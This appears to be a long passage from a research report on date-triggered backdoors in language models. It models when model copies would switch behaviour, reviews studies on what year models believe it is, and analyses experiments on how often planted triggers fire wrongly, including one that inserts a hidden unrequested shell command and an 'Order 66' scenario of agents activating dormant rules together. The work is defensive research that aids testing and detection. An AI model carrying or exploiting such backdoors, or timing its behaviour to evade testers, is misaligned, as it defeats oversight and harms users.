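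Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on real programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each version got a different set so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

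Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 such inputs would be expected. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above that, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

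Some of the common faults were natural misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students from both universities made such mistakes, so a shared classroom does not explain them.

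Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and do not claim that N-version programming never works. Advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the attacks misstated what they had done. For date errors, the experiment shows that it is risky to assume that copies err independently merely because nobody coordinated them. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have much more in common than the 27 programs did. But the experiment does not provide a value for ρ, because its failures came from programming faults and every version received the same inputs, whereas chatbot copies at different firms receive very different ones.

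*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to software versions that teams develop in deliberately different ways, and finds that these differences lower the chance of simultaneous failure. The counterpart for chatbots would be a group of copies built on models with different training cutoffs, and therefore different default dates.

Engineers often use a simpler division than the one into shared and separate variance. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, describe the beta-factor model, which they credit to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to common causes, and defines

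$$\beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{common}}}{\lambda}$$

Even a small β can matter a great deal. Take two identical sensors, of which only one has to work, and test them at intervals of τ. The chance that both are out of action when needed is approximately

$$\frac{\left[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

If λτ is 0.02 and β is 10 percent, the first term is about 0.01 percent and the second is 0.1 percent. The failures counted by β therefore cause about 90 percent of the system's risk.

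The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause makes every component fail at once. That assumption would suit a fault that turned all the chatbots French on the same day, but not a changeover that takes months. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe common causes that act gradually, such as rising temperature or humidity, which make components fail over an interval. The passing of time affects the chatbots in much the same way. β and ρ are also not interchangeable, because β is a share of failures and ρ is a share of variance.

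### Copies that wait for one another

The analysis so far assumes that each copy reacts only to its own inferred date. If a copy instead waits for others to act, its behaviour also depends on what it expects them to do. Economists study such situations as global games, in which players gain by acting together but each has only noisy private information about the circumstances. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced them for two players with two possible actions. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) applied them to speculators who can break a currency peg only if enough of them attack it.

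Suppose that a copy of the chatbot chooses its language, and that its gain from French over English is

$$\frac{t-T}{12} + s - 1$$

where t − T is in months and s is the fraction of other copies that speak French. Before T, French never pays. From twelve months after T, it pays even for a copy that is alone. In between, it pays only if enough others do it.

If every copy knows the exact date, and knows that the others know it, there are two stable outcomes in that middle year, one where all the copies switch to French and one where they all wait. On 1 April 2028, for instance, a copy gains 0.25 from speaking French if all the others speak it and loses 0.75 if none do. The theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

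Small private errors remove this ambiguity. Let each copy's inferred date be right on average, with a separate error and no other information about the date. A copy that infers 1 January 2029, twelve months after T, expects about half of the others to have inferred a later date. Those copies will speak French whatever happens, so its expected gain is at least 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, comfortably above zero. It would therefore speak French at a somewhat earlier inferred date too. Since the others can work this out, a copy with a still earlier date can count on them, and so on. The chain stops where the gain reaches zero, with half the others speaking French:

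$$\frac{t-T}{12} + \frac{1}{2} - 1 = 0$$

That is six months after T. The same argument also works upward from earlier dates. A copy that infers 1 January 2028 expects at most half the others to speak French, so it waits. So does a copy that infers a slightly later date, and so on up to 1 July 2028. Every copy therefore ends up with that date as its threshold, without any communication.

Copies that share a threshold can still switch on different days, because each one switches when its own inferred date reaches 1 July 2028. With separate errors of six months, the changeover again takes 15.4 months. In this model, waiting delays all the copies but does not bring their switching days closer together. The changeover is abrupt only when the separate errors are small.

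Copies that can observe one another can switch together even at ρ = 0. If each copy switches when its inferred date reaches T or when it sees that 1 percent of the group has switched, then with the original lag, the group reaches 1 percent about fourteen months before its midpoint, and everyone else follows immediately. If each copy instead waits until its own inferred date and those of half the group have reached T, the first half switches together at the midpoint, and the rest follow as their own dates reach T.

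An observer who saw only a sudden switch could not tell whether the copies shared a date error or followed one another. Research on loans has to separate similar explanations. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) contrasts contagion between borrowers with Vasicek's model, in which defaults are independent once the common factor is known. For a backdoor that only checks the date, a shared error is the simpler explanation, because copies would need a way to observe one another and a rule for responding in order to follow one another.

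### Correlated activation in populations of agents

Matsuoka studies populations of AI agents, meaning language models with access to tools such as email and file systems. The central scenario, "Order 66", is named after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its commanders. The scenario's defining property is that activation of a dormant rule is correlated across agents, though they need not act at exactly the same moment.

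The analysis uses conditions that are either true or false. The hidden rule must be present and survive until something activates it. The agent must have the authority to act and a target within reach, and the people in charge must fail to contain the damage and recover from it. The rule and its trigger must also have some way to reach enough agents. Matsuoka assigns no probabilities to this chain of conditions because the available studies used incompatible settings.

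The date model adds timing to two of these conditions. At ρ = 0.99, treating the activation condition as either true or false for the whole group is fairly accurate, since nearly all copies switch within weeks. At ρ = 0, the condition becomes true for some copies more than a year before it does for others. Containment depends on this difference, because a three-month response can stop a 15-month changeover.

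Matsuoka treats spreading from agent to agent as a separate route. In an invented example, one kind of agent passes the hidden rule to an average of 0.75 others of its own kind, and a second kind passes it to 0.45 of its own. Both numbers are below one, so neither kind could sustain the spread alone. But each kind also passes the rule to the other, which raises the combined growth factor to 1.092, just high enough for the rule to keep spreading. This spread determines how many agents carry the rule, while date errors determine when those agents act on it.

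Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the complete scenario. Experiments have produced many of its parts, and some have occurred in real incidents. In one incident, a destructive instruction reached users in an official coding extension but failed to run because of a syntax error. Matsuoka holds that evidence for every separate part shows the scenario is technically feasible, but doesn't show that it has happened or how likely it is.

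## Measurements: what year language models take it to be

The examples so far used invented values for the lag and the spread. The closest to real values come from the Stanford study by van Adrichem and colleagues, who measured what year a model takes it to be in two ways. The two results mostly agree when the prompt gives no date, but they can differ by two centuries when it gives one.

### Two ways to find a model's year

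The first measure uses grammar. In 2026, an English speaker would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2050 there" with "will". To find where a language model changes over, a researcher can try "In [year] there" with one year after another and compare the probability of the past forms (was, were) with that of the present and future forms (is, are, will). The associative year is the first year y for which the past forms are less probable:

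$$P_y(\text{was, were}) < P_y(\text{is, are, will})$$

The five verbs account for over 90 percent of the probability on average, so ignoring other words loses little. Six other sentence patterns produced a similar shift from past to present, as did twelve patterns that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019". Another version of the prompt adds a month.

The second measure comes from asking the model what year it is, using the ten wordings mentioned earlier. Some are direct questions, and others are tasks that involve the current year, such as writing a story that begins with it. The declarative year is the average of the model's answers, rounded to a whole year, with the software set to always pick the most probable word.

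A hidden rule could depend on either the declarative year or the associative year. A tester would see the declarative year, because the model states it when asked what year it is. The associative year shows up only in how the model writes about other years.

### How far the estimates are from the training cutoff

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the associative year of 13 base models with each model's training cutoff. A base model has been through pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, but has not yet been tuned to act as a chatbot. The average error was 0.85 years with the year prompt and 0.75 years with the month prompt. More than half of the month-prompt average comes from the 61-month error of OLMo2-7B, mentioned earlier. Without that model, the average is under five months.

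The associative year of OLMo2-7B is 2024 with the year prompt, but the month prompt puts it at January 2029. If this model had a backdoor with a trigger date of 1 January 2028, the backdoor would be off if it used the 2024 value, but on from the first day of use, years too early, if it used the 2029 value. So even within one measure, a small change in wording can change whether the inferred date falls after the trigger date.

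The models also erred mostly toward earlier years. With the year prompt, eight of the 13 models put the year before their cutoff year, four matched it and one put it after. The average shortfall was about eight months.

An older method did much worse. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity, a score of how badly it predicts a text, on every version and took the month with the lowest score as the model's effective cutoff. For the 13 base models, this estimate is always earlier than the training cutoff, by 2.71 years on average.

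That comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that a model's knowledge of a source can be much older than its advertised cutoff, not to recover the last date in the data. The RedPajama model's training data, for example, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in its data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss a lot of them.

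Tests of factual knowledge support the same conclusion. Van Adrichem and colleagues took 18 facts that change over time, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, and asked two sizes of OLMo2 about each one in three wordings. The base models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff 4 percent of the time. They gave an outdated answer 81 percent of the time, and an answer that was never right in the remaining cases. The tuned versions declined to answer more than half the time.

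In another test, the prompt named an event without its year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff, but the models still favoured the past tense. A backdoor that depended on a model's knowledge of recent events could therefore have a much earlier and less predictable default date than one that depended on the associative year.

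All of these errors are distances from the training cutoff. The lag behind the true date also includes the time since the cutoff:

$$\text{lag} = (\text{true date} - \text{training cutoff}) + (\text{training cutoff} - \text{inferred date})$$

Llama 3.1 8B has a cutoff of December 2023 and, like the two other Llama models in the study, an associative date of April 2023. In December 2026, a copy of it with no other cue to the date would be 44 months behind. Only eight of those months are the error that the study measured, and the other 36 are the time since the cutoff. A measure can therefore be very accurate about a model's cutoff even when the model is several years behind the current date.

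### Where the two years come from

OLMo2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check what determines each measured year. OLMo2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, better-quality selection. The smaller model's associative year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

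The researchers got much the same result by counting how often each of the five verbs follows "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. In first-stage text, the past forms stopped being more common than the others at the year 2020, and in second-stage text this happened at 2024. The associative year seems to reflect how people in the training data wrote about each year. The relatively small second stage was enough to move it by two years, and it stayed about the same through later tuning.

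The declarative year developed differently. Before tuning, the ten prompts gave averages between 2011 and 2016, even though the data ran to 2023. The standard deviation across prompts was between 2.3 and 15 years. Instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good responses, cut this variation to zero and produced the answer of 2023 mentioned earlier.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the tuning of the smaller model without the examples that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the examples. The variation across prompts was again zero, but the model now gave 2021 instead of 2023. It gave that year an average probability of 19 percent, compared with 47.5 percent in a model tuned on the full data. Learning to follow instructions appears to be enough to make the answers consistent, and the years in the tuning data appear to help determine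 which year the model gives.

In a further test that supports this, the researchers made eight models by shifting all the years in the tuning data by a fixed amount for each, with target years from 1988 to 2223. The declarative year was within a year of the target for all eight. The associative year matched the target only for 2029. It was 2040 for the target of 2041, but 2022 for the target of 2223.

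The value of zero applies to prompts without date cues, so the threshold model should not use it as the spread of a working copy.

### What a stated date changes

The 94.6 percent success rate mentioned earlier for stated years is for the declarative year. It comes from a version of OLMo2-1B that van Adrichem and colleagues tuned on examples whose system prompt gave the current year as 2023. They then tried every year from 1900 to 2250 in the prompt. The average error of the declarative year was 0.45 years, but the associative year matched the stated year in only 1.7 percent of cases. (A table elsewhere in the paper gives 94.0 and 2.0 percent for the same model.) In a version without this tuning, the declarative year matched in 50.7 percent of cases and the associative year in 1.4 percent.

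The researchers repeated the test on larger and newer models, without extra tuning. The table shows the percentage of stated years that each measure matched exactly.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
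| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

The prompt did not reliably change the associative year in any model, and a model's size did not reliably predict its results. Gemma 3 27B gave the stated year far less often than Gemma 3 12B did. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the associative year matched the stated year slightly more often than the declarative year did. The prompt mostly changed only the declarative year in OLMo2 and the larger Qwen models, but this pattern does not hold for every model in the table. The largest models tested have 27 billion weights, and the results may not hold for the much larger models behind the leading commercial chatbots.

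The 1.7 percent figure also needs careful reading, because most of the 351 stated years are implausible dates for a real prompt. In the two OLMo2-1B versions, the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt stated. Only twelve of the stated years lie in that range, and 1.7 percent of 351 is about six, so all six matches must have come from those twelve years. A model that ignored the prompt would have matched once. The associative year therefore matched the stated year about half the time for years near the cutoff, and never for years after 2030. The result for years near the cutoff matters more in practice, because the true date for a deployed copy is usually only a few years past its cutoff.

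### Evidence for separate mechanisms

If the model stored one current year and used it for everything, a prompt that changed the declarative year should also change the associative year. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore examined the internals of OLMo2-7B to see whether the two measures rely on different parts of the model.

For the associative year, they ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1950, there" and "In 2040, there". They copied one component of the model's internal state from the second run into the first and checked whether the predicted verb changed from past to future. They found that the component controlling the tense is at the last part of the written year and spans layers 4 to 22. When they swapped a randomly chosen component, the model gave the intended tense in 14 percent of cases, which is the share of pairs that needed no change. The same search in a network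 with random weights found no such component.

They found no such place for the declarative year. They switched off small parts of the network, five layers at a time at one position in the prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those that mattered for "Current year:". The first word of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it was unrelated to time. This is weaker evidence, because a method can miss a mechanism that exists.

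Editing the weights of OLMo2-1B gives stronger evidence that the declarative and associative years do not both come from a single stored date, because each can be changed without the other. One method set the declarative year exactly to each of eight target years, while the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Another brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets, while the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

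### Which year a backdoor would follow

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test backdoors, so any conclusion about backdoors is an inference from their results. A hidden rule tied to the declarative year would mostly follow the prompt. If the prompt gave the correct date, the French chatbot would switch close to 1 January 2028.

A rule tied to the associative year might stay inactive long after its trigger date. The next table applies the French chatbot's trigger date to the measured values for the specially tuned OLMo2-1B.

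| Year in the prompt | Declarative year | Associative year | Language if the rule uses the declarative year | Language if it uses the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | English | English |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | French | French |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 | French | English |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | French | French |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | French | English |

In the last column, the chatbot switches to French, goes back to English and then switches twice more. The threshold model can't produce this, because in that model the inferred date moves forward with the true date. If the trigger date were 2031 or later, the associative year would not reach it for any of the stated years, so the chatbot would answer in English even when the prompt gave the year as 2250.

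A real backdoor might not use either measure. It could respond directly to the digits in the prompt or combine several signals. The results do show that a common check, stating a date in the prompt and then asking the model for the year, is weaker than it looks. A tester who gets the right answer has learned the declarative year, but the hidden rule may be using another one.

### Telling a model that it is earlier than it is

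A tester may also want to know whether a backdoor stays off before its trigger date. If the model's training data extend past that date, the obvious method is to tell the model that the current date is earlier. Several studies have examined how well this works, though their purpose was to find out whether a model can make honest "forecasts" of events already in its training data.

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They counted an answer as a success if it changed to fit that date. The average success rate was about 82.5 percent for direct facts, such as who is president, and about 70 percent for words whose meaning has changed, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010.

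The rate fell to about 19.2 percent when the later event affected the answer only indirectly. In one of these questions, the model has a cutoff of 2018 and must give the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50 percent.

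The exact rates depend heavily on the questions, so the 19.2 percent may not hold for other questions. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one of the same instructions with one of the same models, GPT-4o. They measured a success rate of 56.7 percent on the indirect questions, where Gao and colleagues had found 14.4 percent, and 64.7 percent on direct facts, where Gao and colleagues had found 85.5 percent. Asai, Lin and colleagues kept only questions from the two sets that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, later knowledge often got through.

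Asai and colleagues also tested whether distance from the boundary matters. They took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly and asked it whether each had ever occurred. The instructions set the model's knowledge cutoff zero to nine years before the event, so the correct answer was always no. With the basic instruction, accuracy rose only from 67.3 percent when the cutoff fell in the year of the event to 74.9 percent when it fell nine years earlier.

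The pattern near the boundary was not stable either. When the prompt also asked the model to think step by step, the model did best when the cutoff was in the same year as the event. The most successful prompt made the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, which brought the success rate to about 90 percent at every distance. Because "no" was always the correct answer, some of this gain could come from the model answering "no" more readily.

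Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, used prompts that came closer to stating the date, such as "Assume today is 2012-01-28", followed by a question about a later event. They checked that the model knew the answer, then counted how often it used that knowledge despite the assumed date. The tasks included stock prices, the dates of disasters and lists of research papers. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all used knowledge from after the assumed date under each of five prompting strategies, and did so more often when that date was close to the event.

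These results mean that testing a backdoor with a back-dated prompt can cause false activations that would not occur in use. A model trained on news from 2029 may answer in French when a test prompt gives the year as 2027, because the later training data outweighs the prompt. The same backdoor might have stayed inactive in the real 2027, when no such news existed. The results are less informative about the more usual situation, in which the stated date is later than the training cutoff and the model has no knowledge from after the stated date.

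### Dating a text from its contents

Document dating is closely related to inferring today's date from cues. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers answer questions about time, defines document dating as using a document's text to estimate when it was created, usually to the year or month. The two tasks have different answers when the document is old.

*Time-R1* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a task close to what a backdoored model would have to do. It rewarded a model with three billion weights for inferring the month of New York Times stories from 2016 to 2023, given only the headline and abstract. The paper then trained the model to date stories from after the model's original cutoff. On real news from August 2024 to February 2025, the model did better than DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times its size. A model can therefore learn to date material from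 beyond its cutoff, and its estimate of the date need not fall another month behind every month. But news headlines are unusually rich cues to the date, and most models have had no such training.

Models can also make very large errors in dating events. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked models when named events took place. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and all found years easier than months or days. Llama 3.1's worst answer was more than 300 years off. The study's questions were about past events, however, not the present date.

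Dating a text is harder still when it names no datable event and style is the only clue. *Chronologic* (2026) describes a classifier trained to date short passages written between 1680 and the present. On new texts from 1831 to 1930, its error for a single passage was 16.7 years. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), the best of several small models dated ancient Greek papyri with an average error of 55 years, compared with 184 years for a program that always guesses the middle date. The same model's error rose to 97 years when 20 percent of the characters were wrong.

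None of these studies measures, in months, how far a deployed copy's inferred date is from the true date during ordinary work. Their numbers can't be taken as the spread of a modern chatbot, because today's office documents are full of version numbers, prices and names that change within months, while the style of English prose changes over decades. The studies do suggest that a copy's spread depends strongly on the text it handles and could be far more than six months where that text has few datable details.

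A larger spread would greatly change the earlier results. With the same nine-month lag but a hypothetical spread of five years, the French chatbot would respond in French to about 34 percent of requests fifteen months before its trigger date, instead of 0.003 percent. The share of responses in French would take almost 13 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

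## Experiments: how often planted triggers fire wrongly or fail to fire

*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor with prompts that stated the date. This left the model little to infer, so the test mostly measured how well it had learned the rule. Backdoors made more mistakes in many of the other experiments, where the trigger depended on the meaning of a text or the sound of a voice.

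### A trigger on a stated date

Pallakonda's team used a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that does programming tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Every system prompt gave a date. The model was meant to issue only the requested command if the date fell between 2015 and 2025, and to add a hidden command that the user had not asked for if it fell in 2026. The researchers repeated the test at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and its choices become more random as the temperature rises.

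Averaged over all temperatures, the hidden command appeared on 99.6 percent of the prompts from 2026 and on 0.7 percent of the earlier ones. The highest false-positive rate was 2.2 percent, at temperature 0.1. A version of the model that had completed only the first of two training stages did slightly worse, with about 98 percent and 0.9 percent. Pallakonda and colleagues write in their description of the method that such a model tends to misbehave whatever the date, but the 0.9 percent rate on earlier prompts does not support this.

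The two averages are estimates of c and f in the last formula for a single copy, the activation rates far after and far before the trigger date. Suppose the French chatbot had these rates and a sharp threshold. If every prompt stated the correct date, 99.6 percent of its answers on 1 January 2028 would be in French. If it had to infer the date, with the invented lag of nine months and a spread of six months, the figure would be 7.3 percent. At 1,000 requests a day, the false-positive rate of 0.7 percent would produce about seven French answers a day before the trigger date.

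### How much 89 prompts can show

Pallakonda and colleagues describe a test set of 100 prompts, but their percentages don't fit that number. For instance, 97.8 percent can't come from a whole number out of 100, but it matches 87 out of 89. Nearly all the published decimals fit 89 prompts, and two fit 88. The figure of 89 is inferred from these percentages, since the researchers don't report it.

If it is right, the peak of 2.2 percent corresponds to two prompts. With so few cases, the true rate at that temperature could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 8 percent (95 percent confidence interval).

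The perfect scores have the same weakness. At each temperature up to 0.7, the backdoor fired on every prompt from 2026. But a backdoor with a small miss rate p can also get through 89 prompts without a miss. The largest p that would do so at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{89} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{89} \approx 3.4\%$$

Pooling the temperatures gives 1,869 runs (89 prompts, each run 21 times), with seven misses and about 13 false activations. The repeated runs add no new prompts, so they provide no evidence about kinds of requests that the test set doesn't contain.

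The repetition does hint at what caused the errors. All seven misses came at temperatures of 0.8 or higher. If misses fell at random across the 21 temperatures, all seven would land in that range only about 3.5 percent of the time, so random word choice probably caused some of them. The false activations clustered at temperatures from 0 to 0.3, where chance plays little part, so they more likely came from a flaw in the learned rule, although 13 cases are too few to be sure.

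### Dates close to the trigger and after it

Pallakonda and colleagues give one false-positive rate for the whole period from 2015 to 2025 and don't break it down by distance from the trigger date. If the test dates were spread evenly over those eleven years, about eight of the 89 prompts came from 2025, and probably at most one from December 2025. If both false activations at temperature 0.1 were among those eight, the false-positive rate for 2025 would be about 25 percent, although the overall rate would still be 2.2 percent.

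Measuring the false-positive rate month by month would take many more prompts. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate in a given month is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 prompts from that month with no false activations. Covering the 24 months around the trigger date would therefore take about 7,200 prompts.

The test also included no dates after 2026. The researchers describe a backdoor that activates from 1 January 2026 onward, but their test could not distinguish a model that compares dates from one that matches the digits "2026". The digit-matching model would stop activating on 1 January 2027, and every request from then on would be a missed activation.

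Every prompt in the test had a date, and none had other cues that contradicted it. In real use, a system prompt might give a date in 2026 while the user pastes in a log file from 2023. A stated date may change only one of a model's two notions of the current year, so the high activation rate suggests, but doesn't prove, that this backdoor responds to the date in the prompt. Pallakonda and colleagues caution that another model wrote their test prompts, which may be less ambiguous than real requests.

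### Triggers made of several words

A trigger can also depend on what a request is about. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the backdoor fires when a request contains every word of a combination, in any order. One combination is OBS (live video software), Twitch (a streaming site) and RTMP (a standard for sending video). The researchers tested three models on three subjects. The activation rate ranged from 94.3 percent for the weakest one-word trigger to 98.8 percent for the best five-word triggers.

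False activation fell from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent with longer combinations. But the researchers measured this on general queries, few of which were near misses, such as a question that mentions OBS and Twitch when the trigger also requires RTMP. A rate of 0.1 percent means five false activations in 5,000 queries, but if hardly any of those queries were about streaming, the rate is weak evidence about how the model treats people who stream.

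The results for one-word triggers suggest that the models learned looser rules than intended. Those triggers included "OBS", "backprop" and "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug. Depending on the model, between 40 and 60 of the 5,000 general queries activated the backdoor. It seems unlikely that so many queries contained words like these, so the models were probably reacting to something else as well.

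Requiring several independent cues to the date would be the equivalent of requiring a longer combination of words. A single novel set in 2040 would then not activate the French chatbot's backdoor. But while a tester can put all the required words into a query, a real user's request may contain only one usable cue to the date, or none. Under the stricter rule, the backdoor would fail to activate on those requests even long after the trigger date.

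### A trigger on who is speaking

A speaker's identity, like an inferred date, is not written in the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* tests backdoors in speech-to-text models. The backdoored model should write a fixed phrase when one chosen actor speaks and transcribe everyone else correctly. The researchers trained each model three times and tested it on real recordings of the actor from sessions held out of training.

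Activation was less reliable than with a stated date. The model Whisper-medium wrote the phrase on 90.2 percent of Judi Dench's clips when she was the target. For four other actors, the average ranged from 49.9 percent (Dev Patel) to 67.7 percent (Michael Sheen). False activation on a general group of other speakers ranged from 0 to 1.7 percent.

The researchers then tested each actor's backdoor with 20 clips from each of the 16 speakers whose voices were most similar to the actor's by a standard measure. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10.9 percent of these clips activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium, compared with 0.8 percent of clips from the general group. When the target was Michael Sheen, almost none did. For Judi Dench, the rate was 2.8 percent in Whisper-medium and 7.2 percent in the larger Whisper model, which also detected more of her own clips (99.5 percent). This resembles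 the trade-off in signal detection theory, where detecting more true signals also produces more false alarms.

In another test of the larger model, the backdoor activated falsely on 22 of 320 clips (6.9 percent) from 16 speakers who shared Dench's accent. The average again hid a lot of variation, because all 22 false activations came from two speakers. The backdoor fired on 55 percent of those two speakers' clips and on none of the other 14 speakers' clips. Similarity to the target's voice explained only part of this difference.

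The rate also depended on which recordings the researchers used. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B wrote the phrase for 0 and 0.2 percent of the clips in two standard collections of ordinary speech. It did so for 19.5 percent of the clips in a third collection, so a tester who used only the first two would have concluded that the backdoor was highly selective.

Poor sound mainly led to missed activations. Background noise reduced Whisper-medium's activation rate for Dench from 90.2 to 81.4 percent, and an echo reduced it to 83.5 percent. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies reduced the average to 53.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 49 points over the three trained models. A spread that large is possible only if one model hardly ever fired and another fired on nearly every clip. All three had the same target and training method, so test results from one backdoored model may not predict how another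 behaves. False activation on other speakers stayed at about 2 percent or less in all three conditions.

The activation rate also depends on the hidden behaviour. A further experiment used the same model, Whisper-medium, and the same trigger, Dench's voice, but the model had to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a "not". It did so on 35 percent of the clips where this was possible. The activation rate can therefore be low because the behaviour is difficult, even when the model recognises its trigger.

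### Pieces of a trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested whether part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor. One of their triggers, the phrase "Current year: 2024", was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse. They added the phrase, or a piece of it, to 50 such requests and counted how many the model answered. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

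| Text added to the request | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Current year: 2024 | 66 | 58 |
| Current year: 20 | 62 | 52 |
| Current year: | 58 | 60 |
| Current yea | 42 | 20 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |
| Cur | 30 | 22 |

The phrase worked about as well without the year as with it. Each figure comes from 50 requests, so a difference of less than about 20 points, such as Llama's fall from 66 to 58 percent, could easily be chance. Qwen's fall from 60 to 20 percent after the loss of one letter and a colon is much too large to be chance. Qwen seems to have learned to react mainly to the words "Current year:" and much less to the number after them.

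This comparison has no requests without added text, so some of the answers to "Cur" may be ones the model would have given anyway. "Current year:" still produced 28 points more than "Cur" in Llama and 38 points more in Qwen.

A backdoor that fires on "Current year:" with no year at all might well fire on "Current year: 2019" too, though Li and colleagues did not test the phrase with a different year in this comparison. A backdoor that seems to test the date can therefore do little more than react to the way people state dates. If the French chatbot had this flaw, it would answer in French whenever a system prompt stated the date in that form, even years before 2028.

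In Qwen, the phrase worked on 58 percent of requests when it came at the beginning, 48 percent when it came at the end and 34 percent when it came in the middle. In Llama, it worked on between 64 and 66 percent whatever its position.

An older experiment found that shortening the trigger had a much stronger effect. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) used a small model that labels reviews as positive or negative. Its backdoor was meant to make it label negative reviews positive when they ended with "tell me seriously". It mislabeled 99.2 percent of negative reviews with the full phrase, but only 20.9 percent with "seriously" alone. A similar model without the backdoor mislabeled 9.9 percent with the full phrase, so about half of the 20.9 percent may be ordinary errors.

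Raghuram and colleagues also tested the complete trigger outside the short film reviews used in training. The activation rate fell to between 73 and 85 percent on three other collections of film, product and service reviews. It fell to 35.2 percent when they moved the trigger phrase from the end of the original reviews to a random place. Even an exact trigger can often fail to activate the backdoor when the text around it differs from the training examples.

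### Neighbours in meaning

A text can also resemble the trigger in meaning without sharing its wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). An ordinary question about the books should not activate it. After training, the backdoor fired on every prompt that should trigger it and on no others.

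The training examples had included near misses with normal answers, which probably explains much of this precision. Early in training, the backdoor still fired on a significant fraction of prompts that were not triggers. When the researchers retrained the model with an extra constraint meant to hide the backdoor from their detection method, activation on triggers fell to between 13 and 48 percent and false activation rose to between 2 and 13 percent. Both errors can therefore increase together when a model is worse at telling triggers from other prompts.

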